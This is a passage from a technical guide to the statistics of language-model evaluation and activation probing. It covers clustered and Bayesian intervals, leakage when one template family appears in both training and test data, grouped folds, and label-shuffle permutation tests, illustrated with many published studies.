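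*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With a random effect for subject alone, the standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157, because the analysis did not account for all six models answering the same questions. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a direct paired comparison.

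The improved version still assumes that the gap between two models is the same in every subject, apart from noise. If one model is better at law and the other at physics, the gap would change with a new selection of subjects, and 0.0130 does not include this variation. The same applies to two probes that do well on different templates. Generalising to new templates requires a further random effect that lets the gap vary between families.

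Mixed models can also fail without an error message. Mandujano Reyes found that, with weakly clustered right-or-wrong scores, the software sometimes estimated the between-family variance as zero. The model then treats all sentences as independent, so it's worth checking the estimated variance before trusting a narrow interval.

A Bayesian model can handle right-or-wrong scores more directly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend one for small benchmarks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) Each family has its own success rate $\theta_k$, scattered around the overall accuracy $\theta$, and $Y_k$ is the number of its $m_k$ sentences that the probe gets right:

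$$\theta_k\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\,d(1-\theta)\big),\qquad Y_k\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(m_k,\theta_k).$$

The number $d$ controls how similar the families are to each other. The intra-family correlation is $1/(1+d)$, so the running example's 0.3 corresponds to a $d$ of about 2.3. To fit the model, the analyst draws thousands of pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from a prior that is uniform for $\theta$. She weights each pair by the probability it gives to the observed counts, resamples the pairs in proportion to their weights, and takes the middle 95% of the resampled values of $\theta$.

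Bowyer and colleagues simulated data from 100 true accuracies, generating 200 datasets for each at several sizes, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Normal intervals were too narrow even for independent questions. With 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. For clustered questions in small datasets, normal intervals fell short of their stated coverage even with Miller's clustered error. Only the Bayesian clustered model reached the right coverage at every size.

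The simulation gave the Bayesian model an advantage because the data came from the same priors the model assumes. Those priors also imply an average intra-family correlation of about 0.6, twice that of the running example. The comparison didn't include a t cut-off or the wild cluster bootstrap. The simulation is good evidence against using a cut-off of 1.96 with a clustered standard error when data are scarce, but it can't show that a Bayesian model is the only remedy. A Bayesian model is most useful at accuracies near 0 or 1, where the bootstrap fails.

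### 889 items from 25 templates

Schröder's study shows how much the choice of unit can matter. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict what short programs print. There were four training runs, which differed only in their random seed, and each had three rounds. The study used an exam of 889 programs to compare each round with the one before, which gave twelve comparisons.

The planned test counted the programs that only the newer version got right and those that only the older version got right, and treated them as independent. All twelve comparisons passed. But the 889 programs came from 25 templates, so Schröder also computed cluster-robust intervals with 24 degrees of freedom. With these intervals, the first two rounds still showed gains in all four runs, but in the third round only one of the four intervals excluded zero.

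In its third round, one of the runs that failed had gained 93 programs and lost 39, a net gain of 6.1 percentage points with an item-level p-value of 0.0000015. The published figures imply that clustering tripled the standard error of this gain, from about 1.3 to 3.9 percentage points. With clustering, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the gain was −0.5 points.

Schröder then drew a new exam of 2,340 programs from 78 templates. The third round added an average of 2.9 percentage points across the four runs, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.0 that allows for variation between templates and between runs. So the third-round gain was probably real, and 25 templates had been too few to establish it for each run separately.

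The first-round gain looked the strongest on the old exam and held up after clustering, but it failed the test in every run on the new exam. The untrained model had failed all of the old exam's 889 programs, so scores on them were almost certain to rise. A clustered interval does not correct for selecting test items by their outcome.

### Unequal families

When families differ in size, the researcher first has to choose whether to average over sentences or over families. Averaging over sentences gives a template with 35 variants seven times the weight of one with five. Averaging over families gives each template equal weight, which is better if the number of variants only reflects how easily a template could be filled in.

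If she averages over sentences, a few large families can dominate both the score and its estimated error, and the nominal $K-1$ degrees of freedom are too many. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, measure this with an effective number of families,

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_k m_k\big)^2}{\sum_k m_k^2}.$$

This equals $K$ when all families have the same size. If half of the 24 templates had 5 variants and half had 35, it would be 15.4.

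Han and colleagues call a clustered interval informative if $K_{\text{eff}}$ is at least 20, the largest family holds no more than half of the data, and every subset they report contains at least 20 families. The researcher's 24 equal templates would meet these rules for overall accuracy, but not for separate results on emergencies and routine requests, because each of those subsets has only 12 templates. The threshold of 20 is a convention. Han and colleagues fixed the largest-family rule before their first clustered analysis and added the two rules that use the threshold of 20 afterwards.

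Their own data did not satisfy the rule. They were testing whether scorers, including probes, detect a broken chain of evidence in a set of passages or only detect that the text has been edited. Many test records shared source documents, so they grouped the records that did. One dataset had 220 records in 52 groups, with a $K_{\text{eff}}$ of 18.2. Another had 436 records in 30 groups, but a single group contained 76% of the records.

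In the first dataset, a language model used as a judge reacted more strongly to broken chains than to harmless edits, by a difference of 0.139. Treating records as independent gave an interval of 0.025 to 0.262, and resampling document groups widened it to −0.089 to 0.341. Han and colleagues did not treat this as a refutation, because an interval from so few effective groups is inconclusive. They then built a set of 2,276 pairs from a third source, with enough independent groups to satisfy the rule. The new interval was −0.007 to 0.042, so the earlier result did not replicate, though the new source may also differ in other ways.

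A leave-one-family-out check shows whether a single family drives a result. The researcher removes one template's scores, recomputes the accuracy from the other 23, and repeats this for every template. In the running example, the results range from 0.585 to 0.617, so no single template is responsible for the accuracy of 0.60. This range is much narrower than a confidence interval because any two of the reduced datasets share 22 templates. The jackknife rescales the spread to account for this overlap and gives the same standard error as before, 0.059. It also works for AUROC.

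In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine these methods. Their benchmark has 300 pairs of situations, with the two situations in each pair differing in one safety-relevant fact. They resampled 43 template families, repeated the analysis with 51 narrower groups, and left out each template family in turn. Their conclusions about differences between models held in every version. Varying the family boundary is a sensible precaution when the boundary is a matter of judgement.

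### Sentences crossed with concepts

Some experiments combine every item of one kind with every item of another, so each observation belongs to two families. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about a concept such as bread, and measured how strongly the concept appeared in the activations. One analysis crossed 50 sentences with 10 concepts, so each of the 500 combinations shares its sentence with 9 others and its concept with 49.

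If sentences, concepts and the remaining noise contribute variances $\sigma_s^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{50}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{10}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{500}.$$

Suppose sentences account for 10% of the total variance, concepts for 20% and noise for 70%. The 500 combinations then carry about as much information as 43 independent observations. Nearly all of this loss comes from having only ten concepts, so clustering by sentence alone would not account for it.

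Kowalski and colleagues use a two-way cluster bootstrap with 2,000 resamples. Each replicate draws sentences with replacement, separately draws concepts with replacement, and keeps every combination of the two. A combination counts six times if its sentence was drawn twice and its concept three times. The intervals tend to be slightly too wide because both draws include the noise in individual combinations. The few-family problem also remains, and its severity depends on the smaller dimension, which has ten members here.

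The same structure arises in probing when a researcher inserts the same 20 emergencies into each of 24 templates. The sentences about one emergency, such as a swallowed battery, then form a family across templates, so she should resample both templates and emergencies.

### New test families and a retrained probe

All the intervals so far treat the trained probe as fixed and describe how its accuracy would vary on new test templates. That is what a researcher needs to know if she wants to deploy this particular probe as a monitor. To claim that a model's activations represent urgency, she also needs to know whether a probe trained on other templates would have done as well.

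Her cross-validation mixes the two sources of variation without fully measuring the second. It trains five probes, and any two share about three quarters of their training templates. One unusual template can therefore affect the predictions for many held-out families, so the 24 accuracies are not perfectly independent.

Schröder distinguishes three levels of claim in the same way. A test over items supports a claim about two particular trained models. An interval clustered by template supports a claim about programs of those kinds. A claim about the training procedure needs replication with new seeds. Four runs provide limited evidence for this last claim, since even four successes out of four give a one-sided p-value of 0.0625.

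To include retraining in her interval, the researcher can put the whole analysis inside the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly drawing families, refitting the probe and scoring it. The order of the steps matters because copies of the same template can end up in both the training and test data. If she first draws 24 templates with replacement, then randomly divides them into five folds, treating repeats as separate families, on average about 56% of the templates she scores will have a copy in the training data.

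To prevent this, she should assign folds by original template, so that all copies of a template stay in the same fold, or she can train on the drawn templates and test on the ones left out. Either way, a typical draw contains only about 15 distinct templates, so the refitted probes will tend to be less accurate than the original, and the spread of their scores is more informative than their average.

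Rerunning an experiment with new splits or random seeds can't replace adding new families. Li and Kim refitted their grammaticality probes 100 times. For a dataset of 2,000 sentences, they trained each probe on a random 1,600 and tested it on the other 400. They then compared the 100 accuracies with those of probes trained on shuffled labels, using a t-test that treats runs as independent observations. The runs aren't independent, because two random training sets of this size share 1,280 sentences on average. Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 would shrink the standard error tenfold, even though the dataset would still contain the same 2,000 sentences.

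That test measures how reliably the procedure succeeds on one fixed dataset. Li and Kim also required the average accuracy to exceed that of the shuffled probes by at least five percentage points, a margin that doesn't become easier to pass with more runs. Averaging over many splits is still worthwhile because the result then doesn't depend on a single split, but the standard error should not use the number of runs as its sample size.

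### What hand-written families represent

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the training data. The study's probes for evaluation awareness use the difference of class means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. Each model's score measures how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed identical task texts inside them. The 400 scoring examples stayed the same throughout.

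Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between this score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair of framings. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026) had reported relationships with opposite signs, both within this range. Two directions built from the same framings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built from different framings.

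Noël then asked how many framings or scoring examples a comparison between models would need. The reliability of a comparison is the share of variance in the average scores that reflects stable differences between models. With $k$ pairs of framings and $n$ sets of scoring examples, it is

$$R=\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}}+\dfrac{V_{\text{framing}}}{k}+\dfrac{V_{\text{examples}}}{n}+\dfrac{V_{\text{noise}}}{k\,n}}.$$

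Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models, while $V_{\text{framing}}$ and $V_{\text{examples}}$ measure how much the ranking of models changes with the framing and the examples. The last term is residual noise. With one pair of framings and one set of examples, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited examples would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

Noël estimates that reaching the common target of 0.80 power takes about nine pairs of framings, if the true differences between models are as large as those in published scores. The estimate is rough because the main analysis has only four models. The qualitative result also held in two other model families, but with quite different magnitudes.

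Psychologists have long argued over the same issue. In *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) extended Clark's objection about word lists to experiments that show participants a small set of faces or names. They proposed mixed models with random effects for both participants and stimuli, so that conclusions can extend to new stimuli as well as new people. They showed that ignoring either source of variation can seriously bias the test.

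A random effect for templates does the same for a probing experiment, but the interval still applies only to templates written with the same author's habits. Noël's framings have a similar limit because they were designed, not randomly sampled from what researchers write. If three colleagues each wrote eight of the 24 templates, the researcher could at least see whether accuracy depended on the author. But three authors would give her only two degrees of freedom at that level, so the t cut-off would be 4.30.

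## What happens when one family is in both training and test data?

Suppose the researcher had split her 480 sentences at random instead of using grouped folds, training on 80% and testing on the rest. Each test sentence would have about 15 of the other 19 sentences from its template in the training data. Her probe could score close to 100% even if the model's activations contained no information about urgency. If labels differ within a family, a random split can instead push accuracy far below chance.

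### How a probe memorises a family

A simple model of the activations explains both results. Write the activation of sentence $i$, which belongs to family $k$, as

$$h_i=u_k+y_i\,v+\varepsilon_i.$$

The vector $u_k$ contains whatever the family shares, such as topic, wording and length. The label $y_i$ is +1 or −1, $v$ is the direction that encodes it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything specific to the sentence.

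A linear probe with more dimensions than training sentences can fit the training labels perfectly without $v$ by using the family vectors, which identify the template each sentence came from.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a probe that uses the difference of class means. If the classes are equal in size, this probe is proportional to $w=\sum_j y_j h_j$, summed over the $n$ training sentences. It classifies a test sentence correctly when $y_i\,(w\cdot h_i)$ is positive. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so most of the products in this expression are close to zero, which leaves

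$$y_i\,(w\cdot h_i)\approx n\,|v|^2+(a-b)\,|u_k|^2.$$

Here $a$ is the number of training sentences that share the test sentence's family and label, and $b$ is the number from that family with the opposite label. Every training sentence contributes to the label term, but only those from the test sentence's family contribute to the family term. Under grouped folds, $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

In the emergency experiment, a random split gives $b=0$ and $a\approx15$. Even if $v$ is zero, the score is about $15|u_k|^2$ on the correct side. With 8,192 dimensions and randomly oriented family vectors, chance overlaps with the other 23 families would typically shift this score by less than $|u_k|^2$, so the probe would get nearly every sentence right. Families in a real model share some directions, which weakens memorisation, but the inflation can still be large.

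A true/false pair gives the opposite result. If a test sentence's partner is in the training data, $a=0$ and $b=1$. When the label signal is very weak, the family term dominates and the probe gives the test sentence its partner's label, which is wrong. In a random 80/20 split, about 80% of test sentences have their partner in training. A probe that only memorised families would get those wrong and guess on the rest, so its accuracy would be about 10%.

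Larger families with equal numbers of true and false statements show a weaker version of this. Removing one true statement from a family of ten leaves four true and five false, so the training data tend to favour the wrong label. The same memorising probe would score about 26% on families of ten and about a third on families of twenty.

The average value of $a-b$ is $f(m-1)\rho_{\text{label}}$, where $f$ is the share of the data used for training and $\rho_{\text{label}}$ is the label correlation from the variance formula for clustered data. This average is $f(m-1)$ for family-level labels and $-f$ for any balanced family. So $\rho_{\text{label}}$ determines both whether ignoring families makes the standard error too small or too large and whether leakage raises or lowers the score.

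### Probes that score below chance

Yen trained the probe for overridden years on NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset that replaces the answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same type, so the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. Each pair contains the same example with and without the conflict. Yen had 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, far fewer than each vector has dimensions.

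Splitting these pairs by row lowered held-out accuracy from 0.56 to 0.244 at layer 8, where the label signal was evidently too weak to outweigh the family term. The signal was much stronger at layer 20, where accuracy was 0.88 when pairs stayed together. The row-level split also selected layer 20, so the leak did not hide the best layer in this case. But the leak distorts accuracy much more at layers where the label signal is weak, and Yen concludes that accuracy under a leaky split is not usable for choosing a layer.

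*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports that leakage raised one score and lowered another on the same dataset. Each conversation in the dataset had two alternative final replies, one of which a person had preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, passes every token through the same layers four times. Kirin used one probe that read the difference between the two replies' activations, and another that read a single reply and classified it as preferred or rejected.

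In the original version of the study, each pair supplied two rows to the difference probe. One was the activation of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected reply, with a positive label. The other was the same vector multiplied by −1, with a negative label. This probe had no offset, so reversing its input always reversed its score. Once it had fitted one row of a pair in training, it was certain to get the other right in testing. Kirin reported 84.5% accuracy. With pairs kept whole, the figure was 61.5% on 8,000 held-out pairs. (An earlier correction gave 56.5%, which was too low because the pipeline had cut the differing replies off the end of some long conversations.)

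For the single-reply probe, 74% of the test replies had a partner in the training data that followed the same conversation but had the opposite label. Accuracy was 21.75%, and it rose to 54.9% when Kirin split the data by pair. If the probe was also about 55% accurate on the test replies without a partner in training, it must have been only about 10% accurate on the rest.

Kirin had interpreted the 63-point gap between the probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies and not as a property of each one. When both probes rank the same held-out pairs, the gap is 0.7 points, with an interval that includes zero. Linear probes could not have distinguished the two explanations anyway, because $w\cdot(h_A-h_B)$ is the score of one reply minus the score of the other.

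The probe's below-chance score came from identifying conversations it had trained on, although it looked like a discovery about the model and Kirin had published it as the key diagnostic. Reversing the probe's answers would give 78% accuracy on this test set, but the reversed probe would fail on new conversations.

Researchers discussed the same problem on the AI Alignment Forum in response to *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024). The post used Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and negations of them, about 1,500 of each. As a control, Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B to destroy what it had learned, then trained probes on 80% of the statements. The probe for truth scored below 50% on the rest.

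Marks pointed out that splitting a fixed, balanced collection makes the training and test sets dependent, so a probe given only noise can score below 50%. Suppose the statements that mention India are half true and half false. If the training set happens to contain more of the true ones, the test set must contain more of the false ones, and a probe that learns to associate India with truth will tend to be wrong on the test set. A reader had objected that a probe given only noise should learn to predict the more common class and so never score below 50%, which would be right for a large test set independent of the training set.

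A statement and its negation form an even tighter family. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false and "The city of Chicago is not in Canada" is true, so after a random split, most test statements have a partner with the opposite label in the training set. The activations had 5,120 dimensions for about 2,400 training statements, so a probe could easily memorise them.

One proposed fix was to draw the training and test sets separately with replacement, taking perhaps 500 training and 100 test statements from each dataset. This removes the forced imbalance, but about 28% of the test statements would have an exact copy in the training data. Keeping each statement and its negation in the same set is safer, but the imbalance for countries remains unless all the statements that mention a country also stay together.

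### When leakage makes little difference

In the equation above, leakage has little effect when the label term is much larger than the family term. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) provides an example, with probes trained to detect whether an earlier step in a chain of arithmetic contained an error. Each base problem had one context with the correct value and two with a wrong value inserted.

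Their ordinary folds could put versions of the same problem in both training and test data, so they repeated the analysis with each problem confined to one fold. For each of five model variants, the AUROCs from the two analyses differed by at most 0.003, and all were above 0.99. The label signal was strong enough for a probe to work without relying on features specific to individual problems.

The mix of labels also limited the possible inflation. Any siblings that a clean context had in training carried the opposite label. A context with an error could have one sibling with each label, and their effects would roughly cancel. Any effect of leakage should therefore lower the score, and the grouped score was slightly higher in most of the variants. The near-identical scores show that leakage did no harm to this probe, but they aren't evidence that a random split would be safe for a weaker signal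 or for labels that whole families share.

Large datasets with small families also reduce the effect. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether an attempt at a mathematics problem ends in a correct answer. They used 144,000 attempts at 35,854 problems, usually four per problem. When they split the data by attempt, 97.6% of validation attempts shared a problem with at least one training attempt, but usually with no more than three of the roughly 100,000. The AUROC was 0.8165 for both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.814 and 0.809 respectively when they split by problem.

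But a secondary result changed much more. Subhnil and colleagues compared two kinds of failed attempt: those that became unrecoverable partway through, and those that could still have been completed correctly from every point they checked. They measured how much more often the probe misclassified the unrecoverable attempts as successes, after controlling for features such as length and difficulty. For the 4B model, the difference was 0.085 when they split by attempt and 0.037 when they split by problem. They had decided in advance to count only differences above 0.08, so the result would have counted under the leaky split by attempt but did not under the split by problem. A stable overall AUROC therefore does not show that leakage left the other comparisons unaffected.

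### Keeping families together

The remedy is to treat the family as the unit at every step that uses labels or learns from data. For the emergency experiment, the procedure is:

1. Give each sentence a family identifier when generating it, before any shuffling or splitting.
2. Assign whole families to folds, with equal numbers of emergency and routine templates in each.
3. Count the families with sentences in both training and test data. The count must be zero.
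4. Use only the training families to compute the scaling and choose the layer and penalty strength.
5. Train the probe with those settings and score the held-out families once.

The count in the third step takes one line of code and catches mistakes that a description of the method would not reveal. Kirin runs such a check automatically in the companion study of logic questions. The check detects leakage only when members of a family share an identifier, so it still depends on drawing the family boundaries correctly.

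If families are defined too narrowly, near-copies end up in both training and test data. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) demonstrates this outside probing, with classifiers that sort purchases into categories. For trained classifiers that used word features, a random split overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points compared with a split that kept identical item texts together. Grouping identical texts still left near-duplicates and shared brand names in both sets, so these figures may understate the full effect. The accuracy of a baseline that always guessed the most common category barely changed, as expected, because it ignores the text.

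Scoring leaked and unleaked test items separately can exaggerate the effect of leakage. Under the random split, one classifier in the same study was right on 54.0% of items whose text had occurred in training and on 29.6% of the others, but its overall accuracy fell only from 43.8% to 40.4% when the split was corrected. Items that occur only once are probably also harder than recurring ones for other reasons.

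Grouped folds can introduce a bias of their own if they hold out unequal numbers of templates from each class. If the researcher held out one emergency template at a time, the training data would contain 11 emergency and 12 routine templates. This would bias the probe slightly towards "routine", the wrong answer for every held-out sentence. Using six folds, each holding out two templates from each class, would leave ten of each for training.

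Goel and colleagues scale each dimension of the activations using a mean and standard deviation computed from the training data alone. Kirin also uses only the training data to compute principal components, the directions of greatest variation, which served as a compressed input for one set of probes. Neither step uses labels, so including the test data would usually do little harm. Including it when choosing the layer is riskier because that choice depends on the labels.

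The researcher should therefore choose the layer and penalty by an inner round of cross-validation within each training set, again keeping whole families in each fold. If she split the inner folds by sentence, the probe would score higher by recognising templates, and she would tend to choose too weak a penalty. The final score would still be free of leakage, because the outer test families had no part in the choice, but the probe would probably perform worse on them than it could have.

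Goel and colleagues write in their methods section that the grouped analysis selects its layer within the grouped folds, but their results table uses the layer that was best under the ordinary folds. This discrepancy hardly matters for AUROCs above 0.99, but it could account for a good part of the effect when accuracy is 0.60.

### Holding out a whole type

Grouped folds test a probe on new families, but those families may closely resemble the training families. For example, three of the emergency templates describe someone swallowing something. If the researcher holds out only one, the probe can learn from the other two that "swallowed" indicates an emergency. The right split depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

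| Held-out unit | Example | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | New details in a template used for training | The probe works on these 24 templates with new details |
| Family | One template about swallowing, with two similar ones in training | The probe works on new templates of familiar kinds |
| Type | All three templates about swallowing | The probe works on a kind of emergency absent from training |

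A random split by sentence is therefore legitimate if the probe will only be applied to the same 24 forms. It becomes leakage when the researcher presents the score as evidence about urgency in general. For opposite-label pairs, it is hard to imagine any use that a random split would represent, because the probe would have to be applied mainly to the partners of its training sentences.

When families are built from a grid, such as professions crossed with sentence frames, the experimenter must choose which dimension to hold out. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tests whether probes can read markers of groups such as gender or religion from a model's activations. Of its 340 contexts, 220 combine 44 professions with five sentence frames. All examples from a context go in the same fold, including both members of any pair that differs only in the marker. A held-out context can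 still share its profession with some training contexts and its frame with others, so the score supports a claim about new combinations of profession and frame. To claim that the probe works for new professions, an experimenter would have to hold out all five contexts for a profession together.

Goel and colleagues also trained probes on four types of error, such as using the wrong operator or the wrong unit, and tested them on a held-out fifth type. AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and every held-out type, including answers that were off by one. This is better evidence for a general representation of error than the agreement between grouped and ungrouped folds. But they pooled the clean contexts across these tests, so the probes may have trained on some of the clean contexts they were tested on.

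Neither check tests the probe on a kind of arithmetic problem that was missing from its training data. Twelve template functions generated all 500 base problems, so splitting the folds by problem still leaves the same functions in training and test data. Holding out one function at a time would test whether the probe also works on a new kind of calculation.

A lower score on a held-out type is harder to interpret than a lower score under grouped folds. The probe may have relied on features specific to the training types, or the model may represent the property differently in the new type. Marks found that truth probes trained on statements labelled "Alice:" worked well on those labelled "Bob:", but probes trained on ordinary statements transferred less well to negated ones. The weaker transfer limits the claim about a general truth direction, but doesn't show that the accuracy on new ordinary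 statements was inflated.

There are also fewer error types than families. An interval meant to cover error types in general would be based on only five results here, however many problems each type contains.

### A clustered interval around a leaked score

Resampling whole families does not remove leakage. The cluster bootstrap changes which test families count towards the average, but the probe's scores on them stay the same. If those scores are too high because the probe trained on sentences from the same families, every resampled average is too high as well.

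Leakage can also make the clustered interval narrower. Suppose a random split gave the emergency probe an average accuracy of 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across the 24 templates. The clustered interval would run from 0.97 to 0.99. With grouped folds, the accuracy was 0.60 and the interval was 0.48 to 0.72, about ten times as wide. Memorisation makes the probe nearly perfect on every template, which removes most of the differences between templates that the clustered interval is supposed to measure.

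Kirin's difference probe had a reported accuracy of 84.5% and a corrected accuracy of 61.5%. Even if the reported figure had come from only 100 independent pairs, its 95% interval would have run from about 77% to 92%, well above the corrected value. More data would have narrowed that interval and made the wrong value look more certain.

Repeating the split and the training in every bootstrap repetition doesn't remove the leak if the split is still by sentence, because sentences from one family can still end up in both training and test data. A label shuffle can reveal an inflated score if it gives each template one random label, since a probe that memorises templates scores well on those labels too. To correct the score, the researcher has to split the data by family, retrain the probe and score it again.

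## How is a label-shuffle audit run, and what should be shuffled?

A label-shuffle audit measures how high an experiment's main result can go when the labels are unrelated to the activations. Repeating the analysis with many shuffles gives the null distribution, which is the spread of results without any signal, and the researcher can compare her real result of 0.60 with it.

R. A. Fisher described this kind of permutation test in 1935. Much of the work on applying it to classifiers comes from brain imaging, where researchers also have thousands of measurements from few independent units. Golland and Fischl (2003) used it to assess classifiers that sort medical scans into two groups. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes label shuffling as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data.

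### The procedure

For the emergency experiment, the audit runs as follows:

1. Run the real analysis and record its held-out accuracy.
2. Deal the 24 labels out again at random among the templates, so that all 20 sentences of a template receive the same new label.
3. Repeat the analysis with the new labels: draw the folds, choose the layer and penalty strength, train the probes and score the held-out templates.
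4. Record the accuracy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $B$ times, and count the number $b$ of shuffles whose accuracy is at least as high as the real one.
6. Compute the p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

If 49 of 999 shuffles reach 0.60, the p-value is 50/1,000, or 0.05. It is one-sided, because only high accuracies count against the null.

The activations depend on the sentences and not on the labels, so the language model has to run only once. The probes need refitting after every shuffle. With 80 layers, five folds and 1,000 shuffles, that means 400,000 fits, plus any fits for inner cross-validation.

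After each shuffle, the researcher should balance the folds again using the shuffled labels, a step that is easy to forget. Suppose she used six folds, each with two templates from each class, and kept them after shuffling. Some folds would now hold three "emergency" templates and one "routine" template, leaving 9 and 11 for training. The probe would lean towards "routine", the wrong answer for three of the four held-out templates. Null accuracies would fall slightly below 0.5 because of an imbalance that the real analysis doesn't have, and the p-value would be too small. Similarly, if her 0.60 is an average over ten random splits, each null result must also be an average over ten splits.

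### Why the formula adds one

Without a signal, the real result is another draw from the null distribution and is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ results. The chance that $b$ or fewer shuffles match or beat it is therefore $(b+1)/(B+1)$. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) recommends this formula over the common $b/B$, which estimates the p-value but ignores the error in that estimate. With 20 shuffles and a 5% cut-off, $b/B$ rejects a true null in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%.

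The alternative can also produce a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can fix. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. A researcher who probes for thousands of features would have the same problem.

With the correct formula, the test is valid even with few shuffles, but it can detect less. Nineteen shuffles, for example, can't give a p-value below 0.05. Using few shuffles also makes the p-value imprecise. If the exact value is 0.05, the estimate from 200 shuffles has a standard deviation of about 0.015, and the estimate from 1,000 shuffles has one of about 0.007.

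### Exchangeability and the unit of shuffling

The p-value is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that if they carry no signal, every shuffled labelling was as likely to occur as the real one. To check this, the researcher can imagine mixing the real labelling with shuffled ones. If someone who knows only how the sentences were grouped could pick out the real labelling by its pattern, the shuffle is wrong.

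Permutation tests require exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than independence. Lecture slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health list the belief that these tests are free of assumptions as a common misunderstanding. Genes usually vary together, as sentences from one template do, so Phipson and Smyth recommend that geneticists permute tissue samples rather than genes.

In the emergency experiment, shuffling the 480 sentences separately would give nearly every template a mixture of labels, so the real labelling, where each template has a single label, would be easy to spot. Shuffling whole templates passes the check, because any choice of 12 templates out of 24 also gives each template a single label.

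With true/false pairs, each pair has one true and one false statement, so the researcher should toss a coin for each pair and swap its two labels on heads. For larger families with mixed labels, she should shuffle the labels within each family, which keeps its number of positives the same.

| Design | What to shuffle | What the shuffle preserves |
|---|---|---|
| One label per template | Labels of whole templates | Sentences from one template share a label |
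| True/false pairs | The two labels within each pair | Each pair has one true and one false member |
| Larger families with mixed labels | Labels among the members of each family | Each family's share of positives |

Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) used the last of these designs in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, a study of a model that predicts protein structures. Their probe predicts which building blocks of a protein line a pocket where other molecules can bind. They shuffled the labels within each protein because shuffling across proteins would also have changed the size of each protein's pocket. They thought this would have made the null easier than the real task and lowered the threshold the probe had to beat.

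Sometimes the right unit to shuffle is a group of pairs rather than a single pair. Suppose 100 grammatical/ungrammatical pairs use only five verbs, with 20 pairs per verb, and every pair with a given verb contrasts the same two forms, such as "like" and "likes" after a plural subject. In the real labelling, the same form is correct in all 20 pairs. Tossing a coin for each pair would break that pattern, so the researcher should toss once per verb and swap the labels in all 20 of its pairs or in none, which leaves five units to shuffle instead of 100.

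### What happens when sentences are shuffled one by one

Shuffling labels sentence by sentence when they belong to templates makes the null distribution too narrow. Each sentence gets its own random label, so the probe's successes on sentences from the same template are no longer correlated. The null accuracy then behaves like the fraction of heads in 480 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 0.023. About 95% of null results fall below 0.54, so the accuracy of 0.60 on the real labels looks decisive.

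Shuffling the labels of whole templates preserves the correlation between sentences from the same template. With an intra-family correlation of 0.3, the shuffled accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.059 and a 95th percentile close to 0.60. The one-sided p-value is about 0.05, which agrees with the two-sided 0.10 from the t-test on template accuracies. A researcher who used the sentence-level threshold of 0.54 would declare an effect in about 26% of experiments without any signal, instead of the intended 5%.

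The sentence-level shuffle also fails to detect family leakage. Under a random split by sentence, the emergency probe could score 0.98 by recognising templates. After a sentence-level shuffle, training sentences from the same family as a test sentence have mixed labels, so recognising the template no longer helps and null accuracy drops to about 0.50. The audit would therefore appear to confirm the 0.98 even if it came from leakage.

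After a template-level shuffle, a test sentence still has the same label as all its siblings. The probe can memorise these meaningless labels as easily as the real ones, so null accuracy is also near 0.98. An average null accuracy far above chance therefore reveals the leak.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, developed this test for medical data. They trained classifiers to detect Parkinson's disease from smartphone recordings, with many recordings per person. They split the data by recording, so the same people appeared in training and testing, and shuffled the diagnoses by person. For voice recordings from 22 people, the null distribution was centred on an AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of that distribution, so the classifier had learned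 to recognise people's voices and had learned little or nothing about the disease.

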